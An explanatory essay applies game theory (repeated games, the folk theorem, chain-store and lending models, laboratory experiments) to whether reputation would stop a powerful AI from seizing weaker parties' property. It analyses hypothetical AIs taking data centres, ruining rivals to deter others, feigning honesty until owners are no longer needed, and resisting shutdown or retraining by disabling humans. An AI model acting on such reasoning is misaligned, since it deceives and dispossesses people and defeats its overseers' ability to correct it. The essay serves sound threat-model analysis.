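# Would reputation make a powerful AI respect what weaker parties own?

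## Why a strong actor might leave a weak one's property alone

In game theory, an actor's reputation is what others believe about its character, which they infer from its past conduct and use to predict what it will do next. Economists use reputation to explain good behaviour that nobody enforces. For example, a government keeps repaying foreign lenders who cannot force it to, because it wants to borrow again. Writers on AI have asked whether the reactions of others would also give an AI far stronger than any person or state enough reason to leave people's property alone, even if the owners could do nothing to stop it.

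Suppose four people own a data centre with a few thousand chips and a contract for electricity. An AI that runs a much larger computing business could lock them out over a weekend and use the chips for its own work, and the owners could not get them back. But others would notice, including the companies that sell the AI power and chips, its thousands of computing customers, and the two or three similarly capable AIs it trades with. They all own things the AI might want one day.

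A party's holdings are whatever it controls and could lose to a stronger party, such as land, money, computing power or bodily safety. The data centre is part of its owners' holdings. Taking holdings means seizing them without consent, and honouring them means leaving them alone. The power company, the chip maker, the customers and the other AIs are observers because they see how the AI treats someone else and can adjust their own dealings with it.

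### Reputation and the other reasons for restraint

The AI might be stopped by things that have nothing to do with observers. It might be kind, or its developers might have trained it to find theft repugnant. The owners might wreck the chips as they leave, which would make the seizure pointless. A court might order the AI to give the building back, with police who could make it comply. Ellickson, in *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, distinguishes these restraints on bad conduct by who supplies them. Guilt comes from the wrongdoer, retaliation comes from the victim, and everything else comes from third parties, who may act through gossip and ostracism, a private association or the law.

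Reputation is a social sanction, like gossip and ostracism. It could restrain an AI that had no goodwill, even if its victim had no defences and no court could reach it. This makes reputation attractive to anyone who doubts that humans will be able to check a powerful AI's true goals.

Lawyers have often assumed that weak owners depend almost entirely on the state to protect their property. Ellickson cites a famous 1972 article by Calabresi and Melamed in which Marshall, who is bigger than Taney, takes a cabbage from Taney's patch unless the state steps in. Ellickson thinks this view is deeply misleading. His evidence came from ranchers in Shasta County, California, who dealt with straying cattle by their own norms and punished offenders with gossip and exclusion.

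Richman (2012) cautions in *Norms and Law* that much seemingly private order depends on the state. Businesspeople who settle out of court know roughly what a court would award them, so the threat of state enforcement still backs their agreement. Richman distinguishes this from order that rests only on shunning or disdain. The good behavior of merchants who could be taken to court is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would behave if no court could compel it.

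### When honouring pays

Suppose the encounter happens once and has no later consequences. The AI can honour the owner's claim to the data centre or take the data centre. Taking leaves the AI richer by the data centre's value, so it takes. Game theorists call a single encounter like this the stage game. The theory of repeated games is about what changes when players play the same stage game repeatedly and can react to what happened before.

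Repetition with the same four owners would change little, since they can't hurt the AI next month any more than they can today, but repetition in front of others matters. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied agents who change partners over time, where wronging one agent brings sanctions from the rest. He found that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community revises the labels systematically. Evolutionary game theorists study a similar mechanism called indirect reciprocity. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* says that concern for a good reputation can lead people to cooperate even with someone they are unlikely to meet again. The four owners are like that person, since the AI has little to gain or fear from them directly.

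The future also has to be open-ended. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, gives the standard argument with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. The round before then has no future to protect either, and the reasoning runs back to the first round. (The chain-store models get around this by making observers unsure of the actor's character.)

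The discount factor, δ, measures patience as a number between 0 and 1, showing how much a payoff one period later counts today. At δ = 0.95 per year, a payment of 100 next year is worth 95 now, and the same payment in ten years is worth about 60. MIT's *Game Theory* lectures relate δ to an interest rate r by δ = 1/(1+r), so 0.95 corresponds to a rate of a little over 5%.

Now compare the AI's two courses. Let v be its income per period while everyone deals with it normally. If it honours the data centre and carries on, it gets v in every period, and the whole stream is worth

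v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1−δ).

(To see why, call the sum S. Multiplying it by δ removes the first term and leaves the rest, so S − δS = v.)

If it takes, it gets v + G today, where G is the one-time gain. From the next period on, observers react with probability q, and if they do, its income is lower by L in every period for good. Its expected income in each later period is therefore v − qL. A stream that starts one period late is worth δ/(1−δ) times its yearly amount, if a period is a year, so taking is worth

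v + G + [δ/(1−δ)]·(v − qL).

The ordinary income v appears equally on both sides and drops out. Honouring is at least as good as taking when

G ≤ [δ/(1−δ)]·q·L.

We can call this the respect condition. In Slantchev's example, two players each earn 2 per round while they cooperate. If one betrays the other, the betrayer earns 3 once, and both earn 1 in every later round. Here G and L are both 1 and the reaction is certain, so the condition holds when δ is at least 1/2, which is the threshold Slantchev derives.

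Say the data centre is worth 100 to the AI, a reaction would cost it 10 a period, and δ is 0.95, which makes the multiplier δ/(1−δ) equal to 19. If observers react with probability 0.5, the expected loss is 19 × 0.5 × 10 = 95, and taking pays. At 0.6 the expected loss is 114, and honouring pays. The same AI with the same prize goes one way or the other on a modest change in what it expects of bystanders. It is even more sensitive to patience:

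| δ | Multiplier δ/(1−δ) | Probability of a reaction at which honouring starts to pay (G = 100, L = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | none: even a certain reaction costs only 90 |
| 0.95 | 19 | about 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 99 | just over 0.10 |

All of this assumes that observers never forgive. If they are certain to react but shun the AI for only ten periods before going back to normal, it loses about 76 at δ = 0.95, which is too little to stop it from taking the property. Even when their reaction is certain, they would have to shun it for fifteen periods before it did better by respecting the property.

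### What the four quantities mean for an AI

G is the data centre's value to the AI minus the cost of seizing it. If the AI could rent similar chips at a fair price, it would gain only the rent it saves, which may not be much. G would be far higher for an AI that is short of computing power and racing rivals. G also grows with the amount seized. An AI that would not find one data centre worth seizing might still find it worthwhile to seize all of them on the same day, because it would gain thousands of times more while observers would have no more to withhold than before.

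L includes what the observers supply in each period that the AI can't replace, such as electricity, chips, customers and trade with other AIs. It also includes whatever the AI would have to spend on guarding against newly hostile neighbours. If an AI can make everything for itself and nobody can hurt it, L is zero, and reputation gives it no reason to respect property, however patient it is and however many observers would learn of a theft.

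*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* uses q for the probability of knowing another individual's reputation, but here q covers four conditions. An observer must learn of the taking, trace it to the AI, read it as a sign of how the AI would treat the observer, and find it worthwhile to act. If the first three have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and the observer is then certain to act, q is about 0.49, and in the example above the AI takes. An observer can know exactly what happened to the four owners and still conclude that it has nothing to fear. Most of the disagreement over whether reputation would protect humans is about the third probability, the chance that observers see the taking as a sign of how the AI would treat them.

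As for δ, an AI need not share the human taste for having things now. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured how steeply language models discount delayed rewards and got rates three to eight times below those of human controls. Taken at face value, that is good news for the respect condition. But the preference was unstable. Making the models reason step by step before answering increased the pull of the present in a model with 4 billion parameters and produced an odd excess of patience in one with 8 billion. The smaller model also did badly when the researchers set a deadline that only a quick, smaller payoff could meet: about half the time it chose a larger sum that would arrive years too late. (Only leading commercial models were 95–100% consistent on that test.)

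*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a similar problem with choices between a small sum soon and a larger one later. For most of the models tested, willingness to wait did not vary with the reward and the delay as ordinary discounting requires. Assigning such a model a single δ is therefore a simplification, and questionnaire choices are weak evidence of how a far more capable AI would act when it had something real to gain. Developers may also be able to change a model's δ. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a steering signal to the 4-billion-parameter model's internal activity and multiplied its relative odds of favouring the long term by about 3.4.

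δ reflects both patience and the chance of still being around to receive future income. An AI that expects its developers to replace it, and that cares only about its own income, should therefore have a lower δ. With a 10% chance of replacement each period, a δ of 0.95 becomes 0.855 and the multiplier drops from 19 to about 6.

### What the folk theorem adds

So far q has been just a number, with no account of why observers would react at all. Shunning the AI costs them something: the power company loses a very good customer. The folk theorem is the general result about which patterns of conduct can hold together once everyone's reactions are part of the game. (It got its name because game theorists knew it well before anyone wrote it down formally.)

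A player's minmax payoff is the most it can earn when all the others choose the actions that hurt it most and it responds as well as it can. If the AI earns 60 a period in normal times and could still earn 50 if everyone else acted to hurt it, its minmax payoff is 50. No lasting reaction can then reduce its earnings by more than 10 a period on average, so the minmax payoff limits how large L can be.

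*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the classical version. It covers any average payoffs that the players could jointly produce and that give each of them more than its minmax payoff. If the players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those payoffs, meaning that no player gains by departing alone from its strategy. In the proof, everyone plays the agreed actions until somebody departs from them, and the others then hold the offender to its minmax payoff forever. The offender gains once and loses in every later period, so the loss is bigger than the gain when δ is close enough to 1. This is the respect condition when the reaction is certain and L is at its maximum.

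That proof doesn't show whether the punishers would carry out the punishment. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this with a fixed period of mutual punishment that restarts if either player shirks. For three or more, they give the punishers a slightly higher payoff afterwards. This can fail when it's impossible to reward some players without rewarding the others. In their example, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can hurt an offender without suffering just as much, and the result fails however patient the players are. Observers who gain and lose along with the AI would be in something like that position.

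The players must also be able to see what the others did. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky 2024) shows how much a little noise can reduce the gains from cooperation. Two partners each earn 2 when both work, but they see only a good or a bad result. Suppose the result is good 90% of the time when both work and 60% when one shirks. If both always act alike, the best average they can sustain is about 1.67 by Wolitzky's formula, because they sometimes punish each other for bad luck. More patience does not raise it. Observers who can't tell a seizure from a legitimate foreclosure would have the same difficulty with the AI.

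Even with every condition met, the folk theorem establishes only that respect is *possible*. Rasmusen (1992) summarises it as the result that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, and taking is usually among them. Slantchev notes that playing a stage-game equilibrium in every round, whatever anyone has done before, is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. In the data-centre case, this means there is an equilibrium in which the AI takes whenever it can and the observers go on trading with it. Shunning the AI would cost them money without changing what it does next, so they keep trading, which leaves the AI no reason to stop taking. Raising δ does not remove this equilibrium. There can also be equilibria in which observers punish some takings and overlook others, depending on who the victim was.

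The requirement that everyone get more than their minmax payoff barely protects the four owners. Their minmax payoff is what they would keep if the AI and everyone else tried to leave them with as little as possible, which is next to nothing. The requirement is therefore met whether they keep the whole data centre or a single rack.

Slantchev finds it troubling that game theory gives no way to choose between equilibria. Economists usually assume that players will settle on an efficient one, which he calls a justification from outside the theory. Even that assumption does little to protect owners, because a seizure that destroys nothing only transfers property. Economists can count that result as efficient too, unless the fear of more seizures stops other people from building.

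How much observers could help the owners depends heavily on how many powerful AIs there are. A dominant AI is a single AI, or copies acting as one, that no other party or coalition could defeat. In a multipolar setting, several AIs are powerful and none can overrule all the others, so the most important observers are other AIs. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AIs are heading for a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best to disable or destroy the other, and that letting AIs make contracts and hold property would help both escape it. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, expects AIs to spare human property because each would fear losing its own next, though he concedes that a dominant AI would have no such reason. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the opposing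 view that AIs could respect one another's property and still take from humans, just as nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his own hens.

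## The chain-store models and what kind of reputation they reward

The folk theorem requires a future with no known end, and even then it permits almost any pattern of conduct. In 1982 two pairs of economists published models that have a fixed number of encounters and predict a much narrower range of conduct. The models describe a firm that wants to keep competitors out of its markets. They became the standard account of how a strong actor builds a reputation, though the reputation they describe is an unfriendly one.

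### Selten's chain store

The German economist Reinhard Selten published the underlying game in 1978. A chain store, the incumbent, has a branch in each of, say, twenty towns. Each town has one possible competitor, the entrant. The entrants decide one after another whether to open a rival shop, and each of them has seen what happened in the earlier towns. If an entrant opens, the incumbent can accept it and share the market, or fight it with ruinous prices. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs for each town, where a is greater than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1:

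| What happens | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accepts | b | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 |

In a single town, once the entrant has opened a shop, the incumbent gets 0 by accepting it and −1 by fighting, so it accepts. The entrant foresees this and opens. A threat to fight would keep the entrant out if the entrant believed it, but the incumbent would only lose money by fighting.

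Selten showed that, even with twenty towns, the logic of the game rules out fighting the first few entrants to frighten off the rest, although this seems the obvious strategy and seemed so to him. In the twentieth town the incumbent has nobody left to frighten, so it accepts the entrant, whatever it did before. Everybody can work this out, so a fight in the nineteenth town can't change what happens in the twentieth, and the incumbent accepts in the nineteenth as well. The same reasoning runs back to the first town, so every entrant opens and meets no resistance. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that an entrant that had watched the incumbent fight in every town so far would still be completely sure of meeting no resistance in its own.

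### A small chance that the incumbent enjoys fighting

Kreps and Wilson's one change is that the entrants think there is a small probability p that the incumbent is a tough type, which gets 0 from fighting and −1 from accepting. A tough incumbent might have unusual costs, or it might just like fighting. Only the incumbent knows its type.

The solution again starts from the last town. An entrant that expects a fight with probability f gets b − f on average by entering, so it enters if f is below b. In the last town only the tough type fights, so f equals p and the entrant stays out if p is greater than b.

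In the second-last town an ordinary incumbent has a reason to fight. If a fight keeps the last entrant out, the incumbent loses 1 and gains a, which is more. But if p is below b and the ordinary incumbent always fights, the last entrant learns nothing from a fight and comes in anyway. So the ordinary incumbent has to fight only some of the time, just often enough that an entrant who sees a fight raises its estimate of toughness from p to exactly b. Since the tough type always fights, Bayes' rule makes the new estimate p/f, where f is the overall probability of a fight, and setting this equal to b gives f = p/b. The entrant in the second-last town stays out if f > b, which now means p > b².

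Each further town multiplies the threshold by b again. With n encounters left, the entrant stays out if

p > bⁿ.

When b is 1/2, the thresholds for one, two, three and four remaining encounters are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. If p is 1/10, four remaining encounters are enough to keep an entrant out. If p is 1/1000, ten are enough, because 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1,024. An ordinary incumbent with twenty towns and p = 1/10 keeps the first seventeen to itself and earns 17a from them without having to fight. If entrants had no doubt about its type, it would have earned nothing. The first entry comes when three encounters are left, and the ordinary incumbent then fights with probability 1/3.

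Kreps and Wilson require each move to be worth making at the time, even after an unexpected move, and they assume that seeing a fight never makes an entrant think the incumbent is less tough. Under those conditions, and setting aside a few knife-edge values of p, play can only go the way just described, whereas the folk theorem allows many equilibria.

Reputation can matter even if every entrant knows that the incumbent is ordinary, as long as the entrants aren't sure that the others know it too. The incumbent can then fight to impress entrants who might not know. Selten's argument works only if the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. This point is central to Milgrom and Roberts's explanation. For an AI, it would mean that even if researchers established exactly what it wanted, it would still have a reason to bluff unless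 everyone had heard the finding and knew that everyone else had too.

Patience matters here, as it did for the data centre. In the basic model, a payoff in the last town counts as much as one today. Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary incumbent gives in to the first entrant if later payoffs are discounted by a factor δ below 1/(a+1). Fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 now and can at best add a in every later period. Those gains are worth aδ/(1−δ), which is more than 1 only when δ is above 1/(a+1). If a is 2, the threshold is 1/3. The arithmetic is the same as in the respect condition, but there patience keeps the AI from taking, while here it makes the incumbent willing to fight.

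### A reputation for crushing the weak

In these models, the incumbent earns a reputation for crushing weak challengers. The entrants watch closely and revise their beliefs sensibly, and the incumbent cares a great deal about what they think. As a result, it is ready to treat a challenger worse than it would in a single town with no audience, where it would share the market.

Suppose the four owners of the data centre start selling computing to the AI's customers, or refuse to give up an electricity contract that the AI wants. The AI might lose more by ruining them than they could ever make it lose. It might ruin them anyway, to deter the thousands of other firms that are deciding whether to oppose it. Some governments have similarly fought one separatist movement to discourage others. If observers react to a show of force by giving way, L in the respect condition is negative, and reputation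 gives the AI another reason to take what others own.

In the Kreps–Wilson model, only an ordinary incumbent ever accepts an entrant, so a single acceptance reveals its type, and every later entrant comes in. This also gives the incumbent a strong reason not to make exceptions, even for a sympathetic case.

Fighting doesn't actually have to be profitable for an incumbent to deter entry. Kreps and Wilson point out that an incumbent can deter entrants by making a fight possible and raising the probability they assign to its being worthwhile for the incumbent. An AI that visibly acquired the means to shut down other people's data centres might get the same deterrent effect without using them.

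Milgrom and Roberts reach much the same result from different assumptions. Their incumbent definitely loses money by fighting, but entrants see a small probability that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting newcomers, and another small probability that it follows a rule of always sharing. The cost of a fight varies from one incumbent to another, and entrants' alternatives vary too. The first entrants have more reason to try, because the incumbent might be the type that always shares. One fight rules that out, and if many markets remain, later entrants are right to treat another fight as certain or nearly so. An actor that people suspect of being harmless can therefore gain a lot from one early fight. Some entrants have such poor alternatives that they would rather enter and be attacked than stay out. Deterrence doesn't change their decision, so they enter and the incumbent fights them.

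Milgrom and Roberts thought real firms behaved like this. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, it fought fierce price wars with Maxwell House. They suggest that these wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision to stay out of New York City, but admit that motives are hard to establish in such cases. A firm that cuts prices to beat a rival in one city looks much like a firm that cuts them to warn rivals in the next city.

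So far only the incumbent has had a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also model an incumbent that repeatedly faces the same entrant, with each unsure of the other's type. The entrant might be a stubborn type that does better by entering even if it has to fight. Whoever gives way first reveals itself as ordinary and loses the rest of the game, so both hold out and lose money in what economists call a war of attrition. At each moment, each has a small chance of giving up.

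Which side has the advantage depends on the stakes as well as the reputations. Under Kreps and Wilson's formula, with a = 2 and b = 1/2, the incumbent has the advantage whenever the entrant's chance of being stubborn is below the square root of the incumbent's chance of being tough. An incumbent with a 1% chance of being tough is therefore evenly matched with an entrant that has a 10% chance of being stubborn. The incumbent can match the entrant despite a worse reputation because it has more to win than the entrant does for each unit it loses in the fight.

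An entrant fights such a war only if it expects to face the same opponent again. Kreps and Wilson found that when each entrant plays just once, an ordinary one has little reason to bluff and nearly always gives in at the start. Scattered owners who each deal with a powerful AI once would be in that weak position. A government acting for all of them would be in a stronger one, as would a second AI that expected to meet the first again.

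### The mirror game

Now suppose the strong actor wants the weak party to deal with it. An owner decides whether to place some chips in a facility that the AI runs. If the owner keeps the chips, both get a little. If the owner places them in the facility, the AI can honour the arrangement, which benefits both, or take the chips. Taking them is even better for an ordinary AI but disastrous for the owner.

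If the last encounter is known, backward induction works in this game exactly as it does in Selten's. The AI would take whatever the last owner handed over, so that owner stays away. The AI then has no reason to honour the previous owner's claim, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter, so nobody hands over anything. A small chance that the AI is an honest type prevents this. An ordinary AI then honours owners' claims until near the end, to be mistaken for the honest type.

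Economists usually illustrate this with loans. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, analyzes a version used in laboratory experiments, in which one borrower meets eight lenders in turn. A lender gets 40 if the borrower repays, loses 100 if the borrower defaults, and gets 10 for not lending. An ordinary borrower gets 150 from defaulting, 60 from repaying, and 10 if it receives no loan. An honest borrower prefers to repay.

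A lender breaks even if the chance of repayment is 11/14, or about 0.79. The steps are the same as for the chain store, and with n rounds left the lender is willing to lend if the chance of honesty is at least (11/14)ⁿ. If 33% of borrowers are honest, the equilibrium runs as follows for a borrower that has received every loan so far and repaid it:

| Round | Lender's belief that the borrower is honest | Chance that an ordinary borrower defaults |
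|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 1 |

The early repayments don't raise the lender's belief that the borrower is honest, because both types repay in those rounds. That belief rises only once ordinary borrowers have begun to default, since a borrower who still repays is then more likely to be honest. (From the fifth round, lenders are indifferent between lending and not lending, and they lend with probability 9/14.) So lenders are most confident in the eighth round, when an ordinary borrower is certain to default.

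The lenders in this model at least know which round they are in. Owners dealing with an AI might not know how many more times it will need them, and the AI might have a much better idea. If so, a long record of respecting their property would be poor evidence of how the AI will act when it no longer expects to need them.

### Which of the two games an AI would be playing

The chain-store game and the lending game both have a strong actor that meets a series of weak ones, who are slightly unsure of its type. The games reward opposite conduct because the chain store earns most if entrants stay away, whereas the borrower earns most if lenders come forward. Each strong actor therefore takes an immediate loss for the sake of later gains. The chain store loses 1 by fighting an entrant, and the borrower gives up 90 by repaying.

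Which game a real situation resembles depends on whether the strong actor wants more or less of the weak party's activity. An AI is like the borrower if it needs people to sell it electricity, lend it equipment or let it run their factories. It is like the chain store if those people compete with it for land and power, take it to court or try to have it shut down.

The same party can easily be both reliable and ruthless. A bank may be scrupulous with depositors and merciless with debtors, and its customers can understand both. Similarly, an AI might build a reputation for paying its suppliers on time and for ruining anyone who obstructs it. Owners would be safe as long as they offered something it wanted and didn't get in its way. Their property would be much less safe if they mainly affected the AI by occupying a site it wanted to use.

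### Honesty is harder to show than toughness

A strong actor that nobody fears can correct the mistake by fighting the entrants who come in. But if people don't trust it, they stay away, and it has no way to show that it would have treated them well. Under Schmidt's rule for updating beliefs, if a round passes without a loan, the next lender believes exactly what the last one did.

In the loan game with eight rounds to go, the threshold for lending is (11/14)⁸, or about 0.145. If only 14% of borrowers are honest, the first lender refuses. The second lender has learned nothing and faces a higher threshold, because fewer rounds remain, so it refuses too. Nobody ever lends, and even an honest borrower never gets a chance to prove it. A chain store that starts with too little reputation can still build one, because entrants give it a chance to fight. In a two-town game with b = 1/2 and p = 1/10,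 the first entrant comes in, and if the incumbent fights, the second entrant's estimate of the probability that it is tough rises to 1/2.

Entrants who stay out also learn nothing about the chain store, but this isn't equally bad for both sides, because the chain store earns the payoff *a* in every town where they stay out.

This obstacle disappears when the holdings are already within reach. A homeowner doesn't choose whether to expose a house to an AI that could seize it at any time, so others can see the AI leave the house alone each day without anyone having to trust it first. How much they learn depends on whether an ordinary AI would have wanted the house, because every type of AI gives up little by leaving alone something it has no use for.

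People whose belongings are all within the AI's reach also lose a way to punish it. The lenders can punish a borrower only by refusing the next loan, and these people have nothing similar to refuse. They need something else that the AI wants and can't simply take, such as skilled work or access to a site it doesn't yet control. A mining company deciding whether to let the AI run its mines might well look at how it has treated the homeowners. If there is no such company, others may still see that the AI behaves well, but it gains nothing from that.

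### What patience guarantees, and how reputations fade

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a general version of the incumbent's advantage. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once and see everything that happened before. The long-lived player's Stackelberg strategy is the fixed course of action it would most like to commit to. If the opponents give any positive probability, however small, to its being a type that always follows that strategy, then in every Nash equilibrium a sufficiently patient player earns almost as much as it would if it could really commit, or more.

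The chain store shows roughly why. With b = 1/2, an entrant comes in only if it thinks the probability of a fight is at most 1/2. If the incumbent then fights, the next entrant's estimate of the probability that it is tough at least doubles. An estimate that starts at 1/1000 exceeds 1/2 after nine doublings, and entrants then stay out, so an incumbent that always fights will face at most nine entrants. Suppose a = 2 and all nine enter in the first nine periods. The incumbent loses 1 in each of those periods and gets 2 in every later one. Its discounted average is about 0.89 per period at δ = 0.95 and 1.74 at δ = 0.99, compared with 2 if it could have committed to fighting from the start.

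This guarantee is for the strong player. In the chain-store game, the incumbent gets nearly everything and the entrants get nothing. In the mirror game, the strong player would most like to commit to honouring the arrangement, so the guarantee would also benefit owners, but it is weakest there. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem is for games in which both sides move at once, and they have to modify it for games played in sequence, because two different strategies may look the same to opponents. Until someone hands over chips, an AI that would honour the arrangement has the same record as one that would take them.

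The models so far also assume that everyone sees exactly what the strong actor did. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies games in which observers see only a noisy public signal of what a player did. It proves that a player cannot keep up a reputation forever for conduct that would not be credible if everyone knew the player's type. An ordinary AI's honesty in the mirror game and an ordinary incumbent's toughness are both conduct of that kind.

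The reason is that a very good reputation is hard to damage, which makes it tempting to abuse. Say owners are 99% sure that an AI is honest. An honest AI's dealings look like a taking 5% of the time, perhaps because of a disputed foreclosure, while a real but disguised taking looks like one half the time. After one suspicious report, the owners are still about 91% sure. With the lenders' threshold of 0.79 they would carry on, and the AI could expect to get away with it. If it does this regularly, though, the suspicious reports pile up faster than honest dealing could explain, and in the end the owners work out what it is. (A second report in a row would already bring them down to about 50%.)

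This result is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's. Their guarantee covers the value of the whole stream of income as seen from the start, and a reputation can be worth a great deal before it fades. But if observers can't see an ordinary AI's conduct clearly, we shouldn't expect its record of good conduct to last indefinitely.

Schmidt's own contribution was a lending model in which lenders believe that players sometimes make mistakes, with chance overriding their decision and picking a move at random. A borrower can then survive one default, but only with a good record. If people believe that chance intervenes more than about 29% of the time, an ordinary borrower stops repaying in the second-last round, because even a borrower with a good record is too likely to be refused a loan by accident. In Kreps and Wilson's model, by contrast, a single act destroys a reputation. They admit this,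 and remark that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is.

### How people play these games

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had people play the eight-round lending game for money. Each borrower met a series of lenders who could see the borrower's record. The share of borrowers whose payoffs made them prefer to repay was 33% in some sessions, 10% in others, and zero in a final set. Participants played the whole game many times.

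The players ended up fairly close to the equilibrium, even though it is complicated. Camerer, Ho and Chong describe the typical pattern in *Behavioural Game Theory*. Lenders lent in the early rounds and rarely in the last two. Ordinary borrowers seldom defaulted early, but usually defaulted in the last two rounds if they got a loan. The pattern became sharper as the players gained experience.

However, the borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than they would in equilibrium. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this if lenders arrived with a "homemade" belief that 17% of the borrowers with ordinary payoffs would behave honestly anyway. In the sessions with 33% honest borrowers, this raises the lenders' starting belief that a borrower will be honest to about 0.44 and moves the first deliberate defaults from the fourth round to the fifth. The estimate was roughly 17% in all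 three designs, including the one in which no borrower had a reason to be honest. Schmidt finds this striking but not conclusive, since each estimate rests on behaviour in a single round.

A follow-up by Neral and Ochs, which Schmidt also describes, went less well for the theory. They reduced what an ordinary borrower could gain by defaulting. In equilibrium this should leave borrowers' behaviour unchanged and, oddly, make lenders lend *less*, because lenders in the later rounds lend just often enough to keep an ordinary borrower undecided. Neither prediction held. (Their borrowers dealt with the same lender for six rounds, which may have changed how people played.)

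The main test of the chain-store game is *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994). A single monopolist met a different entrant in each of eight periods. Monopolists whose payoffs did not reward fighting still regularly fought the early entrants at a loss, both in sessions where some monopolists had payoffs that rewarded fighting and in sessions where none had. They did not follow the backward induction that Selten described. Yet the data also contradicted several specific predictions of the Kreps–Wilson model, and Schmidt reports that adding a homemade belief like the one in the lending game would not reconcile those predictions with the data.

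People may reason more simply than the models require. In *Behavioural Game Theory*'s account, lenders learn from experience whether lending tends to pay, without ever reasoning about types, and the more sophisticated borrowers teach them by repaying early on. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tests this account on 28 sessions of lending and entry games, with about 25,000 observations. The account fitted modestly better than an equilibrium model that allows for mistakes, and most players turned out to be sophisticated. If this account is right, a reputation can influence observers who do no Bayesian arithmetic.

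The experiments are good evidence that people readily build both kinds of reputation, even when nobody has told them that tough or honest types exist. They are weaker evidence about how much reputation restrains people when the stakes are large. A borrower in the laboratory could gain 90 tokens by cheating, and couldn't use them to stop needing lenders.

### The choice of the small doubt

The results of these models depend on which unlikely type observers have in mind. An ordinary incumbent fights because the entrants think it might enjoy fighting, and an ordinary borrower repays because the lenders think it might be honest. Kreps and Wilson suspected, though they had no formal proof, that by choosing this small uncertainty cleverly "one can get out of a game-theoretic analysis whatever one wishes". They added that nothing in game theory helps to choose it.

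In the laboratory, the participants brought the doubt with them, from a lifetime of dealing with other people. It is much less clear what they would suppose about an AI. A developer that trains its AI to respect property, and publishes how, gives people some reason to expect an honest type, and the ordinary AI in the mirror game could then imitate that type. But observers could just as well expect an AI that respects the property of those who can retaliate and takes from everyone else. An ordinary AI could keep up that reputation while emptying the four owners' data centre.

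## The view that trade and secure property would protect humans

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs own property and make contracts, as does Guive Assadi. Neither proposal assumes that AIs would care about humans. Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on what an AI would lose if it could no longer trade with people, while Assadi's is meant to work even if people had nothing left to trade.

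### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that the law treats as its developer's property and whose goals only partly match the developer's. The developer wants to switch it off or retrain it, because a better-matched replacement would be worth more. Either would leave the AI achieving little of what it wants, so it has a reason to resist. If the developer notices it resisting, police and governments will take the developer's side. The AI therefore does best to disable humans in general, and humans who foresee this do best to strike hard too.

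In the model, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. An attacker aims for permanent victory, since a partly defeated opponent could recover and retaliate.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If they don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if they had left each other alone. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. They are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of the resources in dispute, and that attacking is better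 than being attacked. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game.

In this model, threatening the AI with punishment adds no deterrence, because the AI already expects its developer to shut it down. A treaty in which both sides promised not to attack would also fail, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

A legal protection against deletion works only for some payoffs. The AI will accept working for humans if that leaves it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. Humans will offer such terms only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to share, but not if there is only 3,999. The AI would also know that humans could withdraw the protection later.

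### Why trade changes the sums

Small bargains are easier to enforce. Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, each party would prefer to take what the other promised and deliver nothing. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each gets 3 if both deliver and 1 if neither does. If only one delivers, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but a court can solve it because the court still exists after a breach and can make the cheater pay damages and legal costs. Cheating then brings only 2, so both parties deliver.

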